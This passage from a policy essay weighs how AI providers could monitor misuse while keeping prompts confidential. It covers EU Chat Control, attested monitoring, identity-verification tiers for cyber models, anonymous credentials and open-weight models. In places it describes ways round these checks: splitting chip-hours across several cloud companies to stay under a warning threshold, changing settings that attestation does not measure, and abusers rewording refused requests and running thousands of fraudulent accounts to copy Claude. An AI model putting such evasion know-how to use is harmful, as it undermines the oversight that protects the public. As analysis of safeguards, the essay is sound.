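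The closest precedent is client-side scanning, in which a user's device checks content before encrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Critics feared that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as protest symbols. Apple said it would refuse, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022, so that promise was never tested.

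The European Union has debated a similar measure for more than four years. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary law lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028.

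The dispute is now over what companies may look for under permanent rules. According to the article's Chinese edition, at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known abuse images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to sexually abuse them. The European Parliament would allow searches only for known images. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament also insists on specific targets and a judge's approval.

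Each extension requires software to interpret more. A program can find a known image by comparing fingerprints, but it needs a classifier to recognise a new one, and it has to read conversations to detect grooming. The campaigner Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon untargeted scanning. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reported on December 2 that civil society groups feared a late expansion of surveillance in the talks, which were due to end on December 8.

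This history shows that governments do press for wider searches but can lose, since encrypted messages have so far been dropped from the proposal. Opponents could fight each change because the drafts, or leaked accounts of them, were public. A misuse monitor for AI would be easier to widen than Apple's scanner, because it already reads whole conversations and would need only a new instruction.

Supporters of attested monitoring reply that nobody could change that instruction secretly. If a government ordered an AI company to search for protest organisers, the hospital would receive a new plan and could refuse to sign it. If the company altered the program instead, attestation would expose the change. Customers can also read what the monitor looks for, because the plan is in ordinary language. Apple's scanner offered less protection because users could not tell which images its fingerprints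 represented.

This reply is strong against secret expansion but weaker against open coercion. A government could ban any AI service whose customers had not signed the wider plan. Every customer would know about the search but could avoid it only by giving up hosted models. Officials could also insist from the start on a vague category such as "threats to public safety" and later interpret it broadly without needing a new signature.

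A secret order might also target anything attestation does not cover. Gloria Z warns that a program's settings can change its behaviour without changing its measurement, and notes that Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's system. A government with power over a chipmaker or a data centre could also attack the hardware. These methods take more effort than sending a company a confidential letter and are more likely to be discovered, so attested monitoring would still make secret surveillance harder than it is today.

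## Identity checks, restricted access and open-weight models

Providers can also limit misuse without searching prompts. They can check customers' identities and reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for those who pass a stricter check. Both methods would still work under confidential inference, because they rely on information that customers supply before using the model. But neither method shows what approved customers do with the model or affects people who run open-weight models themselves.

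### Customer checks for models and computing power

The law requires cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whose identity to check. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey that concentrates on AI agents, reports that the United States had no federal law on AI identity as of April 2026.

Cloud companies could check customers too, since they rent out the GPUs on which people train and run models. An American executive order of October 2023 called for them to verify foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes fuller checks that would cover a customer's true owners, key staff and stated purpose. Each cloud company could make such checks fairly easily. It would be harder to stop a customer refused by one company from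 going to another, or from splitting the work among several.

Ansari reviews a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) and raise a warning as a customer nears a legal threshold. The companies would not look at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 1 million chip-hours and the warning came at half of that, a customer who needed the full million could avoid the warning by renting 250,000 from each of four companies.

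Such counts are meant to catch the training of large models. Running a finished model takes far less computing. Eight GPUs use 8 × 24 × 7 = 1,344 chip-hours in a week, about 0.1% of the threshold in the example. Software can recognise training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work. Those signals would not reveal whether someone was using a model to write ransomware or discharge letters. When a model is misused, a cloud company's identity check mainly gives the police a name to start from.

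### Stricter checks for hacking tools

The skills used to find and fix a software flaw also help to exploit it, so Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

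| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
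| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The hospital's security team would probably need only Defense Access. An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its registration number. Firms that test other companies' defences need further evidence for Red Team Access, such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, which already had some say over who could use the company's strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos. In June, Anthropic restored certain organisations' access with the government's permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

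Identity checks don't stop an intruder who has stolen an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. A seven-day limit would have interrupted the activist who used stolen keys to attack European parties for a month, although someone who can steal one key may be able to steal another.

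The rules also cover resellers. Members need separate approval to do security work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let outsiders prompt the model directly. The users of the banned biology platform regained access to Claude through partners of roughly that kind.

In practice, vetting has come with more monitoring. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention and, by default, human review of automated flags, unless they already have an exemption for its most capable models. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. That may be reasonable for people who write exploits, but it means the tiers provide little evidence of how well identity checks work without the added monitoring.

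OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. In August it added Blue and Red tiers and a model for approved users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Applicants supply extra identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures supplement the company's other safeguards and are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders of essential services, partly through subsidised access, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

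### What Project Glasswing achieved

The best-documented case of restricted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on April 7, 2026. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 150 more organisations joined in June, for a total of roughly 200 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place.

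By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6%, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard reproduced on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He called the company's "trust us" attitude a big problem.

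Anthropic had already addressed part of this in its update. It said that many reports were recent, some patches had not been counted, and maintainers were so overloaded that a few had asked it to slow down. It expected many more patches soon. In October, however, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

All these figures measure what defenders found and fixed. To learn whether keeping Mythos from everyone else prevented attacks, researchers would have to compare attacks before and after models of similar ability became widely available.

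### Proving identity without linking it to prompts

A provider that checks passports and also runs the model can connect a name to a conversation. Several cryptographic methods can keep the two separate.

For a digital identity proof, a government or professional body signs a statement about a person, who stores it on their phone. The European Union's eIDAS 2.0 regulation requires digital wallets that can hold such statements. A doctor could use one to prove that she has a medical licence without giving her name. Services could link her visits if her phone showed the same signed statement every time, so the phone needs to show either a fresh copy for each use or a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid one. These proofs keep unlicensed people out of a restricted medical service. But if the doctor misuses the service, the provider cannot ban her, because her next proof will look like any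 other doctor's.

A one-per-person credential makes bans possible. An issuer checks that each person receives only one secret number, *k*. For each service, the person's phone computes a pseudonym, P = H(k, service), where H is a hash function, and proves that it used a valid *k*. Each person always has the same pseudonym at a given service, so a banned user cannot simply open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Two services see different pseudonyms for the same person and cannot match them.

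This approach links all of a person's conversations with one service to a single pseudonym. If the provider can read them and one contains the person's name, the provider can link the rest to that person. People might also sell or lend their credentials, and a government could issue extra ones to its own hackers. Still, the operators who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at once to copy Claude would have needed a credential for each account.

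Prepaid anonymous credits avoid the lasting pseudonym. Suppose the doctor buys 100 requests. Her phone picks a secret number *k*, and the provider adds a commitment to it to a public list, much as Tornado Cash records a deposit. For request number *i*, the phone computes another secret, a = H(k, i), and sends the provider two values:

- a tag, T = H(a)
- a number, y = k + ax, where x is a hash of the request

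It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that both values come from some *k* on the list and that *i* is between 1 and 100. The provider can tell that a paying customer sent the request, but can't tell which customer it was or whether two requests came from the same person.

If the doctor spends one credit on two different requests, the tags will match and the provider can work out *k*. Suppose k = 7 and a = 3, though real systems use far larger numbers. A request with x = 2 gives y = 13, and one with x = 5 gives y = 22. The provider divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x* to get a = 9/3 = 3, and then k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. It can then cancel her remaining credits. A single request would not be enough to find *k*, because many pairs of *k* and *a* fit one equation.

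Harmful prompts need a separate check from double spending. A classifier inside the TEE could flag a harmful request, and the provider could add that request's tag to a blocklist. Before each later request, a user's phone would have to prove that none of the blocked tags came from its *k*, which would take longer as the blocklist grew. The abuser would lose their remaining credits, but the provider would never learn their name. WhatsApp's private AI service could use something similar, since Meta currently would not know whose account to close after an alert.

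The abuser could buy new credits under a new secret. To discourage this, the provider could require a deposit that users forfeit for abuse. With a $50 deposit per account, replacing the nearly 5,000 accounts in the pool that Anthropic banned would have cost almost $250,000. But a false alarm would cost an innocent user their deposit, and a provider that kept the deposits would profit from its mistakes. The provider could instead sell credits only to people with a credential limited to one per person, but this would exclude people who lack the right documents.

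Each of these methods controls who can get access or return. A program or a person still has to read a request to decide whether it was abusive.

### Open-weight models and the capability gap

People who are refused by a provider, or who don't want to be monitored, can use an open-weight model instead. Small models run on a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take up 500 gigabytes and need at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting eight at an assumed price of $3 an hour each would cost about $4,000 a week. The cloud company would know who was paying but couldn't read the prompts if the customer rented confidential hardware. The hospital could do the same with its patient records, or buy the machines and avoid the cloud.

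Both the hospital and an attacker would have to accept a weaker model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models available through a provider, and further behind those the leading companies have not released. The gap differs by task. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of security flaws, but could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview.

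The companies that restrict access do not expect their lead to last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release the models without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also expects such abilities to spread beyond a few American companies before long.

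A developer could try to make an open-weight model safer before releasing it by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because users cannot recover missing knowledge by rewording a request. But a model that is generally good at programming could probably still work out much of what was removed. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the removed material, and the developer could not recall the copies.

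### Whether open weights make monitoring futile

If dangerous users can switch to an unmonitored model, strict monitoring of hosted models may mostly reduce the privacy of the people who stay, such as doctors and lawyers. This argument is convincing for harms that don't require a leading model. An operation that writes political tweets in batches of 50 would lose little by moving to an open-weight model, so it would be hard to justify storing every customer's prompts for a month to catch it.

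The argument is weaker for difficult attacks. The abusers in Anthropic's threat reports reworded refused requests, stole API keys and opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, even though they could have downloaded other models for free. They evidently thought Claude was worth the extra effort. However, this evidence is one-sided. A provider's reports cannot include attackers who had already left, and the operators copying Claude's answers could not have used another model instead.

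Supporters of monitoring can also argue that a temporary lead is enough. If attackers have to wait six months for an ability, defenders can use that time to repair their systems. Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that a well-staffed organisation can make good use of a head start. But open-source maintainers had patched only about 6% of the reported flaws by May 22, although that was just six weeks after Glasswing began. If fixes stay slow, an attacker who later gets a comparable open-weight model may find many of the remaining flaws unpatched.

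The case for monitoring a particular ability therefore weakens as open-weight models catch up, which happens at different times for different abilities. Abusers who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves would still use hosted ones, and monitoring could still catch some of them. But a provider that required prompts to be stored because its model was unusually good at hacking would need another reason once anyone could download an equally good model.
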